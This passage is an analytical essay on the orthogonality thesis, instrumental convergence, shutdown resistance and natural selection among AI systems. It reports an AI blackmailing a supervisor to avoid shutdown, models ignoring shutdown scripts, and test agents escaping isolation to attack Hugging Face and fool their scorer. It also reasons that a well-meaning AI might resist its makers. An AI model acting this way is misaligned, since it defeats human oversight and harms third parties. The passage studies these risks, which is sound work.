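- Stability: an agent with a strange goal will keep it while making itself more intelligent.

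Bostrom claims only that more or less any goal is possible at more or less any level of intelligence. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings may not be easy in practice, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligent part.

The difficulty claim comes from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky edited. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and we would remember to eat in the meantime. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to work out the same things we would, which are how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plan would produce the most. So it would need no blind spot or twist in its mind to go on wanting them. The claim doesn't cover goals we couldn't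 achieve even if paid, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. It also doesn't mean that every type of AI can have every goal, since some designs can care only about their own sensory input.

Arbital supports the stability claim with a story about Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would lead him to kill. A paperclip maker would refuse to become kind for the same reason. According to the entry, the thesis would be wrong if it were especially hard for an agent to make sure it kept any goal other than being nice to all thinking beings. The difficulty claim therefore depends partly on the stability claim.

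The likelihood claim doesn't follow from the possibility claim. The French writer Georges Perec wrote a novel without the letter e, which shows that such novels are possible but not how common they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often wrongly move from the possibility claim to the likelihood claim. When its writer polled readers on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. Some of them may only have meant that neither strictly implies the other, and in a differently worded poll 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility.

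The post also gives reasons to expect intelligence and goals to be related in practice. Nearly all developers want an AI that people can live with, so if that kind is about as easy to build as any other, most AIs will be like that. The easiest route to high intelligence might also be to copy human brains or imitate evolution, and the resulting AIs might then have roughly the goals of people or other evolved creatures. The post presents these as guesses, but they could be right even if any goal can go with any level of intelligence.

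### Armstrong's three steps

Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* (2013) is the most detailed argument for the thesis. Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals are about intelligence itself, such as "I want to be an idiot!" He excludes these goals, and goals so complicated that the agent couldn't function, such as one that takes five years to check. His narrower thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

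Armstrong first argues that an intelligent agent could, in theory, have any goal. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and Armstrong says it will pursue whatever goal we give it. No real computer could run AIXI, so he imagines asking something like it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design would work, an intelligent real-world agent with that goal is possible. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that for some goal, every attempt to build such an agent must fail, even if a whole society worked on it for a million years.

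A reader of the draft pointed out that AIXI can only maximise a reward that reaches it through its senses, so we can't simply give it a goal about the outside world. Armstrong said he would see what he could rescue. The mistake weakens his example more than his conclusion, since the million-year challenge doesn't depend on AIXI.

The next step concerns AIs as intelligent as people and assumes that we can build them. Armstrong notes that human beings include saints, serial killers, foot fetishists and conceptual artists, and that a digital copy of any of their brains would have the same goals as the original. To go beyond human goals, he considers a man with a gun to his head. The man will do almost anything the gunman wants, and the threat doesn't make him less clever. So an engineer could write a program in which one part wants above all to survive, and a simple monitor threatens to erase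 that part unless it makes progress towards some measurable goal. The program as a whole would then pursue that goal.

This trick seems less reliable with a cleverer captive, since someone who only wants to live will also look for a way to take the gun. The draft of *General purpose intelligence* said in its abstract that we could build human-level AIs "with any goal", but the published version claims only "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" at this step.

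Armstrong then turns to superhuman AIs, where he thinks the thesis is most vulnerable. He argues against the idea that all the superintelligences people could design would end up with the same few goals. A builder with a particular goal wants its creation to share that goal and will do everything it can to stop the goal from changing, so convergence would require almost all such builders to fail, including those who saw the problem coming. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. A human-level AI with any goal could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the best one, so together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. He also quotes an online commentator whose point is that a chess computer would not start feeding the hungry however good it became at chess.

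The argument strongly supports the possibility claim. It also goes some way towards showing that people could build such agents, although Armstrong admits that human-level overseers could not control an AI that was "fantastically superhuman". It doesn't establish the likelihood claim. Armstrong thinks the range of likely goals will narrow as engineers learn more, until only the goals designers intended and a few particular kinds of error are left. The argument doesn't establish the stability claim either, because it assumes that builders who try to prevent drift will often succeed. Another reader raised the possibility that an AI could start with any goal, but that even a small amount of drift would eventually carry it to one particular goal. Armstrong's first step and Berglas's image of the pencil are both compatible with this.

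### Taylor, Land and the angle between intelligence and goals

Two lines at right angles are independent because moving along one doesn't move you along the other. The philosopher Nick Land pictures a diagonal instead, on which greater intelligence brings particular goals with it. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a position between independence and Land's view in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She thinks agents' values change as they become more intelligent but don't all become the same. She rejects full convergence because the standard theories of ideal reasoning leave open what an agent values. She also rejects the difficulty claim because she doubts that a mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same.

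One of her arguments starts from decision theory, in which an ideal agent scores each action by multiplying the probability of each state of the world by the value of the action's outcome in that state, then adding up the results. The agent picks the action with the highest score. Suppose you think rain and sunshine are equally likely. Carrying an umbrella is worth 10 to you in rain and 4 in sunshine, and going without one is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Carrying it scores 7 and going without scores 5, so you take the umbrella.

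A woman might think that rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but care half as much as you do about anything that happens in the rain. Her scores would be about 4.7 and 3.3. Both are exactly two-thirds of yours, and the same would be true of any other action, so she would always choose as you do. No one could tell from your choices which of you has the unusual beliefs and which has the unusual values. Because beliefs change as an agent learns, Taylor suspects that values do too.

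She regards this as one of her weaker arguments. It shows that we can't tell from behaviour where beliefs end and values begin, but an engineer can build a machine that stores them separately. Deep Blue's rule for scoring positions was separate from its search through possible moves, and searching further didn't change the rule.

Taylor relies more on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It works like a betting market, in which many programs bet on whether each statement is true and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and the market could end up giving such a statement almost any probability, so different systems of this kind don't all reach the same answers even if they run for longer. But the probabilities still change over time as the programs' bets make them more consistent with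 each other. She expects the goals of a mind with limited computing power to behave similarly.

Taylor's argument about concepts is easier to apply to a friendly AI. We state goals in terms of the things we think exist, and learning more can change which things those are. "Paperclip" is a useful category for people who buy stationery, but it may be awkward for a mind that describes the world in terms of fundamental physics. The same is true of "person". A friendly AI might have to decide whether a perfect digital copy of your mind would be conscious, and whether it would be you. Taylor notes that people who have thought hard about such questions are more likely to accept answers that others find bizarre. So an AI could remain devoted to human good while its idea of human good moved far from ours.

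She guesses that intelligence and goals are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean they are independent, but says she isn't sure what question this is an answer to. Land's view, as she and her critics understand it, gives little reason to care which AI gets built. The computer scientist Wei Dai replied that aligning AI matters as much as ever, as long as mature superintelligences can have different values and people could endorse only some of them. That seems right whether the angle is 3 degrees or 90, though at 3 degrees designers would have much less choice over an AI's goals.

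### The price of a fixed goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* follows Land further than Taylor does. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, and denies that we should expect one to emerge from competition and self-improvement. Its argument has five steps:

1. An agent's goal is part of its picture of the world, so when the picture changes, the agent has to work out again what the goal refers to.
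2. This takes computation. A paperclip maker must keep the idea of a paperclip coherent through every change in its physics, and go on caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of its training. It must also turn down changes to its own mind that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips.
3. An agent that values intelligence and open options for their own sake avoids most of this cost, because the things it wants are also the things that help it compete.
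4. When agents compete and improve themselves, those that avoid the cost tend to beat those that pay it.
5. If competition has a final outcome, it will therefore be agents that pursue intelligence itself.

The last three steps rely on Land's idea that, under selection, the instrumental goals most agents share, such as staying in operation and thinking better, turn into final goals. The post describes a similar change in people, whose urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

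The second step is the weakest, because the post doesn't estimate how many resources this would take. A superintelligence might need only a tiny fraction of its computing power to keep track of what a paperclip is. The post concedes that a paperclip maker can do science and gather resources without valuing them for their own sake, and says that what matters is whether its motives will hold up over time. *Orthogonality is expensive* instead describes an advantage for narrow systems. A system with a narrow purpose can ignore everything irrelevant to it and exploit patterns that recur in its work, while a system able to pursue any goal needs extra resources for its generality. On this view, a narrow AI could be the more efficient competitor in its own niche. One reader of the April post made a similar point, noting that ants do extremely well without much intelligence and suggesting that a world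 where copying takes few resources might favour huge numbers of small, fast agents. The post's author replied that ants aren't competing with us to run the world, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

Several readers complained that the post attacks a view nobody holds. One asked who had ever said to expect a self-improving AI to stay tied to a crude goal left over from its training. This reader thought that even the difficulty claim is about designing a mind from scratch, with a deep understanding of intelligence and no competitors. On that reading, defenders of the thesis can agree that some goals are obviously more likely than others to come out of a competition. Another reader added that people think AI is hard to make safe partly because it is hard to preserve an AI's goal as its picture of the world changes.

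The author asked why, in that case, people still feared an AI that became superintelligent while pursuing something worthless. The second reader said the risk was significant because selection isn't always the main influence on an AI's goals, especially over limited periods. The complaint is right about the thesis as Bostrom and Arbital state it, but some people hold the view that worries the author. The disagreement is about how strongly and how soon selection shapes an AI's goals.

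Readers also doubted that learning changes goals much. One remarked that physics students don't usually lose their taste in art or stop having sex after a course in quantum mechanics. Another replied that losing one's belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. These cases suggest that the effect depends on whether the goal relies on the belief that changes. Someone who keeps the Sabbath to please God may stop when he becomes an atheist, but someone who keeps it because he enjoys a day with his family probably won't. A friendly AI would therefore be more robust if its concern for people didn't depend on a disputed theory about what people are.

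The post identifies lock-in as the crux, because an AI with a crude goal needs to win only once if it can then prevent any rival from arising. It responds that a sole ruler must still repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for surprises, all of which require intelligence. But a ruler can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. One that wanted paperclips could improve its mind for a million years to protect its factories and still want paperclips.

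The post lists results that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable AIs that keep their training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or rigid agents that regularly beat intelligence-seeking ones in complex environments. Human good is surely harder to define than a paperclip, so if a fixed goal is enough of a disadvantage to make a paperclip maker lose to its rivals, a friendly AI would probably lose too. The post doesn't claim that the winning agents would be kind to us.

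### Whether greater intelligence would bring morality

Some people hope that a superintelligence would be good without anyone making it so, because it would understand morality better than we do. Hendrycks points out that this hope depends on three premises: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs will act on them.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason can discover moral truths. One commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that an AI might need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that the same ability might lead any mind that has it to one particular goal. The commenter's evidence was that humans, who can improve their decision methods through philosophical reasoning, also tend to choose their goals that way. Good philosophers also dislike arbitrary choices, and might come to see most goals as arbitrary.

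Another participant asked why we should believe this of philosophical ability when we wouldn't believe it of mathematical ability. Armstrong said nobody knows enough about philosophy to call the suggestion likely. The commenter replied that nobody knows enough to call it "very unlikely" either, as Armstrong's paper had. That reply is fair and leaves the premise open.

Moral truths could also be bad for us. The commenter's example of a goal that might not be arbitrary was to seek pleasure and avoid pain. If that were the whole of morality, a superintelligence might conclude that human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, and replace us with something happier. The April 2026 post suggests that value may lie in richer thought, beauty and understanding, and that human brains are probably not the only things that can move the world towards them. Someone who agrees could think the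 universe was going well even after the last human had died. The hope succeeds only if the truth gives human beings a secure place, and many moral theories don't guarantee us one.

The orthogonality thesis disputes the third premise. The philosopher David Hume held that no one acts on beliefs alone, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, an AI could know every moral truth and not be moved to act. Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, an AI might lack the ability to grasp them fully and still be a superb planner. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. We may call him irrational, but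 he could still be excellent at predicting events and getting what he wants.

In Arbital's account, the paperclip maker might predict very accurately what people will say about right and wrong, and use the predictions to get its way. But it chooses actions only by how many paperclips they will produce. So it doesn't disagree with us about morality, and moral arguments give it no reason to choose differently. We could define "intelligent" to exclude such a machine, but the machine would be just as powerful. Defending the premise would require showing that ignoring moral truth makes an agent worse at predicting and planning, which nobody in this debate has done.

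Each premise might be plausible even if all three together are not. Someone who thought the first 70 per cent likely, and each of the others 70 per cent likely given those before it, should give the conclusion about a 34 per cent chance. Even if the conclusion were true, the moral AIs would have to compete successfully with any AIs that became very powerful without being moral.

### A possible friend

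The case against convergence also allows for a friendly AI. If intelligence doesn't force an agent to want only its own survival, or only more intelligence, a superintelligence could want the good of humanity. Arbital adds the condition that we could say how to be nice if someone paid us a billion dollars to do it. People can partly meet this condition. A well-paid nurse can work out what will help a patient, and an AI could work out the same things because it cared about the patient. But this establishes only that a friendly superintelligence is possible, as a sand counter is. It doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build one or how likely it is to last.

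## Survival as a means to other goals

An AI with almost any final goal would have an instrumental reason to stay switched on, so it could come to protect itself without any natural selection. It would need only a goal and enough understanding of the world to see what might stop it from achieving that goal. Berglas rejected this account, but many people who worry about AI accept some version of it. Its critics mostly dispute how strong the effect is.

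### The chess robot

The standard example comes from Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. He attributed the danger to "drives", by which he meant tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them, rather than feelings.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose only final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games. Suppose it wins ten games a day and expects to run for another 1,000 days, but there is an even chance that a roboticist will unplug it tonight. It would lose ten games by spending a day guarding the plug, but about 5,000 on average by doing nothing. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing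 in its goal counts against murder. It also has reason to harden its body, back up its data and keep copies of itself in different places.

The robot would also protect its goal. If someone tried to give it the additional goal of playing checkers, it would resist because it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows exceptions when the alternative is worse. A defeated military AI might accept new goals that preserve some of the old ones if the victors would otherwise destroy it, and an AI that had run out of money might let a marketer pay to change its goals.

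A chess-playing robot needs computing power to search for good moves, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also want to make its search more efficient. An improvement takes resources only once but helps for as long as the robot runs, so the robot should make improvements early. Eventually it would redesign itself completely.

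Almost any other goal could replace chess in this argument. A friendly AI can't help anyone while it is off, and it would do less good if someone replaced its concern for people with something else. Bostrom's 2012 list, which is much like Omohundro's, consists of self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue these because they are useful for so many final goals.

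The derivation assumes that the robot has only one goal and that the goal has no end point. A robot whose only goal was to win this afternoon's game would lose nothing if someone unplugged it tonight. The derivation also assumes that the robot knows it has a plug and considers actions other than chess moves, neither of which was true of Deep Blue. Omohundro himself thought designers could counter the drives by giving AIs cooperative goals and backing these up with laws and enforcement.

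### When survival stops being useful

An agent that wants to survive only as a means to its goal will give up its life when that serves the goal better. The paperclip maker, for example, will turn its own hardware into paperclips when no other matter is left.

An AI that values survival only as a means to its goal could have reason to let itself be destroyed. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make paperclips, and engineers build a new machine that makes twice as many from a tonne of steel. If the AI trusts the new machine to go on making paperclips, it should hand over its steel and let the engineers melt it down. An AI whose final goal was to exist would fight the engineers. However, Omohundro points out that even an AI with many copies will usually want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to its goal than of theirs.

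*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem about this kind of choice, proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Someone may press a button that shuts an agent down, and the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to press it. Most of Thornley's six assumptions are standard rules of consistent choice, and another is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, except for the effects. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown will press the button itself.

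If a friendly AI thought it could do much more good by staying on, it would have a reason to resist its makers for humanity's sake. If it thought it had become dangerous, it would shut itself down. So even if an AI protected itself, that wouldn't show that it had stopped caring about people.

### Machines that never evolved

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks people fear AI because they imagine it to be like an animal. Boudry and Friederich quote his view that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not pass through natural selection. He concludes that intelligence and survival are "decoupled" in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds a similar view. He regards intelligence as skill at reaching goals, and thinks it comes with a taste for domination in humans because a competitive process produced us.

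Omohundro's robot never had a survival instinct, and its makers set its goal, but it guards its plug because it has worked out that it will win more games that way. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to friends, whereas members of his audiences had stood up red in the face to object.

LeCun and Pinker are right that a machine that didn't evolve has no particular reason to want survival or power for its own sake. This removes the most direct reason to expect an AI to love dominating others, as some people do. But if LeCun means that such a machine won't protect itself, his premise that intelligence serves whatever goal we set suggests the opposite, because serving a goal includes removing obstacles to it, such as threats to the machine. Language models may also pick up self-protection from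 their training, since they learn from text written by evolved creatures, most of whom fear death, and could copy that fear.

Boudry has replied that talk of AI "goals" is misleading, so survival may not serve any goal. He also thinks developers should aim for AIs with no self-preservation instinct, like the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that wants to be eaten and recommends parts of its body to the diners. Farm animals still resist being killed after thousands of years of domestication, which shows how hard it is to breed this instinct out. But people would not have to remove it from an AI that never had it.

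Thorstad describes a small-scale experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where touching a button made the game last longer. They rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for showing no preference between short and long games. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having. These agents would pass up a long game half the time, however many coins it offered. The experiment does show that an agent can be competent without trying to prolong its own operation, at least in a simple grid game.

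### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro's argument is persuasive for a chess robot, but it doesn't establish what share of all possible goals would favour staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) answered this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* for a simplified kind of world called a Markov decision process. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's actions move it between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns each state a number for how much the agent values being there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other rule earns more reward over time. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

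They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it as follows:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The average is over many reward functions R. V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s already, which the agent can't affect. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off for good gets the reward for being off, which averages 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3, so it has more power than the agent that is off.

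The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and settle in one of three other states, and it cares only about where it ends up. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of another state produces a reward function that favours carrying on. Across all the ways of assigning the same four rewards to the four states, each state is best equally often, so three-quarters of the assignments favour carrying on.

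Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If the possible futures after one choice include a copy of all those after another, then at least half of the versions of any reward function favour the choice with more futures. Many worlds in which an agent can be switched off have this structure. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that having more such copies strengthens the tendency, and raised the figure from a half to three-quarters for an example in the earlier paper. They suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

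These theorems count possible reward functions, but nobody picks an AI's goals at random, and "most reward functions" includes huge numbers that no developer would choose and no training process would be likely to produce. The theorems also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which no real system does outside very small worlds. Turner and colleagues made no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI would become plausible, and left extending the theory to systems that learn for future work.

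According to Thorstad, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar made a start on this. They considered an agent whose training didn't settle what it wants in unfamiliar situations, and assumed it was equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. They then used a similar swap to show that, in a new situation where it can shut down, the agent will probably avoid doing so if it cares enough about the future. Thorstad disputes the assumption. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never encountered one. Likewise, an AI that has learned to comply with some shutdown requests may also comply with new ones. His objection to the assumption seems right, although an AI could also learn the wrong lesson from its training.

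Turner himself has argued that reward is not what trained systems optimise. Reward adjusts a system's behaviour during training, but the system may end up wanting something other than reward, or nothing in particular. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites this argument as a reason for caution about applying the theorems to such systems, and leaves open whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Critics of Berglas similarly distinguish what selection favoured from what an agent wants.

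### Useful to have and worth pursuing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. In *Instrumental Divergence* he points out that Bostrom inferred that an AI will try to get more money from the fact that having it may be useful, which doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take up their time and probably fail.

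Gallow imagines an AI, Sia, who might want to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible. She wouldn't stop on the way to improve her mind or gather resources, because that would delay the delivery. Gallow proves that if Sia's desires are random, then in any single decision she is just as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse, provided that she expects them to have different consequences. With three options, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance. This holds even if one of the options is to preserve her own life.

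He does find three biases. Sia is more likely to keep her desires, to choose options that leave less to chance, and to choose options that give her more choices later. None of these is the same as wanting to survive. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, preserving her life might leave more to chance than ending it, so the bias towards leaving less to chance could even favour shutdown.

The third bias is close to Turner's result. If staying on leads to a hundred possible futures and shutting down leads to one, the future that Sia likes best is probably among the hundred. So Gallow and Turner disagree less than their titles suggest. Gallow objects that this doesn't make catastrophe the default outcome. His result also has little bearing on an AI with a known, open-ended goal, such as the chess robot. He mentions that training an AI for a task might make it more likely to want to do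 that task, in which case what matters is whether staying on helps with the task, as it would for many tasks.

Gallow counts keeping one's goals among the biases, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Once an agent has dropped a goal, they argue, dropping it hasn't set back any goal the agent still has. Defenders of goal preservation can answer that the agent decides beforehand, while it still has the goal. Gandhi, for example, refuses a pill that would make him want to murder because he still cares about the people he would kill.

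Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim has much predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more critical, and finds none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis strong enough to support the claim that AIs will disempower humanity.

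Part of Thorstad's case concerns agents with more than one goal. Staying on might help an AI finish its work but go against its wish to respect what people want. Whether it would choose to stay on depends on its other goals and how much it cares about them, and the thesis doesn't specify either. He adds that an existential catastrophe would itself ruin many goals, since few of the things an AI might want for people would survive it.

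Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to stay on and still prefer to shut down if people ask it to. A request is also evidence, so if a person who usually wants the AI's help urgently asks it to stop, the AI should become more confident that carrying on would be a disaster. Some researchers have used this idea to design AIs that are uncertain what people want and therefore accept correction.

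This works for an AI that cares at least somewhat about people and thinks they might know something it doesn't. Thorstad says defenders of the shutdown argument need to show that AIs will lack such concern, and that this is a much stronger claim than saying they won't always do what we want. The second condition seems more likely to fail as AIs become more capable. Even a well-meaning superintelligence might be so confident in its own judgement that a human request would hardly change its mind.

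### Experiments on shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an experiment in which Claude 4 had access to a set of fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that the experiment suggests some leading models may already resist shutdown in some situations. But the researchers had put exactly the two facts a blackmailer would need into the emails, so the result is better evidence that the model can blackmail someone than of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

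The most thorough study that Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

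Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had asked the models to finish the problems and hadn't asked them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers did ask, GPT-5 resisted 0 per cent of the time and o3 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. When they added that it should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that the instruction took priority over every other. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise in some leading systems and can be difficult to eliminate.

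Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the instructions were unclear. When they told three leading models that they could shut themselves down by carrying on and asking for the next problem, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models, as the reason for the shutdown, that the developers were going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted more after hearing this. The result fits much better with models that were trying to finish a task and unsure which instruction to follow.

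A model that ignores a shutdown because it misjudges which instruction matters most can still be dangerous. It keeps running when people expect it to stop, and in an emergency they may not have time to reword the request. But Thorstad is right that the study is limited. It used one kind of task, with nothing harmful at stake, and after the researchers gave clear instructions, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. It provides little evidence about what a much more capable AI would do if its goal conflicted with human survival.

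### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

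Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The agents could already produce the right flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find out on Hugging Face how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not put such a check in place. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment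 problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned their attention to the system that would score them.

The agents' goals seem to have been about the task. When agents wrote about tampering with their transcripts, the investigators found that they always wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts, and some crashed or ended their own runs while sending the others useful information. If survival had been their final goal, they should have refused. They may have had little to lose, though, because the agents recruiting volunteers looked for ones with little budget left. Some volunteers also believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did.

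A chess robot of Omohundro's kind wouldn't have helped a rival to win either. METR found the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They also gathered resources that would be useful for many goals. Cotra said in a September interview that they had worked hard to get better internet access because they thought it might help the group in some general way, without any specific plan to use it for cheating.

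The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. The evidence about motives comes mostly from the written reasoning of the agents being studied, which may leave out some of what influenced them.

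## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it has a goal and can see what threatens it. Natural selection requires no such insight from any AI, only a population in which some AIs spread faster than others. Hendrycks builds his argument on two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.

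In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", Dan Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish in the evolutionary sense. In that sense, an AI that takes over an office's work and leaves the staff jobless is selfish even if it does not know what a person is.

If selection only *may* dominate, it doesn't follow that selfish AIs are probable. The argument needs a premise closer to Hendrycks's claim, on his slides for *Introduction to ML Safety*, that selection *will* dominate. For the argument to work, selection has to act on AIs, and strongly enough to outweigh other influences, such as developers' intentions.

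Hendrycks illustrates the difference with two invented stories. In one, a laboratory finds a simple recipe for human-level intelligence and sells it at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own. Its researchers are trustworthy, and their intentions shape nearly every AI in the world. In the other, which he calls more realistic though far from certain, companies adapt AIs to their own purposes, and some replace the rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". AIs with the looser rule generally do better because they have more options, and rivals copy them. Selection drives the outcome of the second story but has little effect in the first, because the AIs there vary so little.

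### The three conditions applied to AI

Lewontin's first condition is variation. Hendrycks expects many AIs, because they are already spreading task by task and several can work in parallel. Their owners will want different things, such as defence for an army or profit for a company. He adds that a group of differing models is more accurate than a single one, and that variety protects against shared faults, as planting several kinds of seed protects a farmer against one disease.

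These are good reasons to expect AIs to differ in their skills, but weaker reasons to expect them to differ in how they treat people, which is the variation that matters for friendliness. A hospital needs the different skills of surgeons, nurses and accountants, but it gains nothing if some of them dislike patients. The story about the two rules gives a better reason to expect differences in how AIs treat people, because the companies in it differ in what they let their AIs do.

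Many AI models are single entities that can't generate variants of themselves, so *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) denies that heritable variation is naturally present in modern AI systems. But people create variants of them. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, notes that Hugging Face hosts more than three million models. Most are fine-tunes (models given further training for a purpose), distillations (models trained to imitate another's output) or merges of a few foundation models, which are large models built for general use. Researchers have already mapped their family trees with the methods biologists use for species. However, models descended from a few ancestors may also share whatever attitude to people those ancestors had.

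The family trees are evidence of retention, the second condition, which doesn't require biological reproduction. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch usually reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks adds that rapid progress doesn't undermine retention, because AIs might change beyond recognition within a year even though each version could still be much like the one before it.

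The third condition is that some variants spread more than others, which is clearly true of AIs. The traits that Hendrycks says could help an AI spread include being useful, merely seeming useful, and being awkward to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same three conditions to other technologies and describes one result as "survival of the most addictive".

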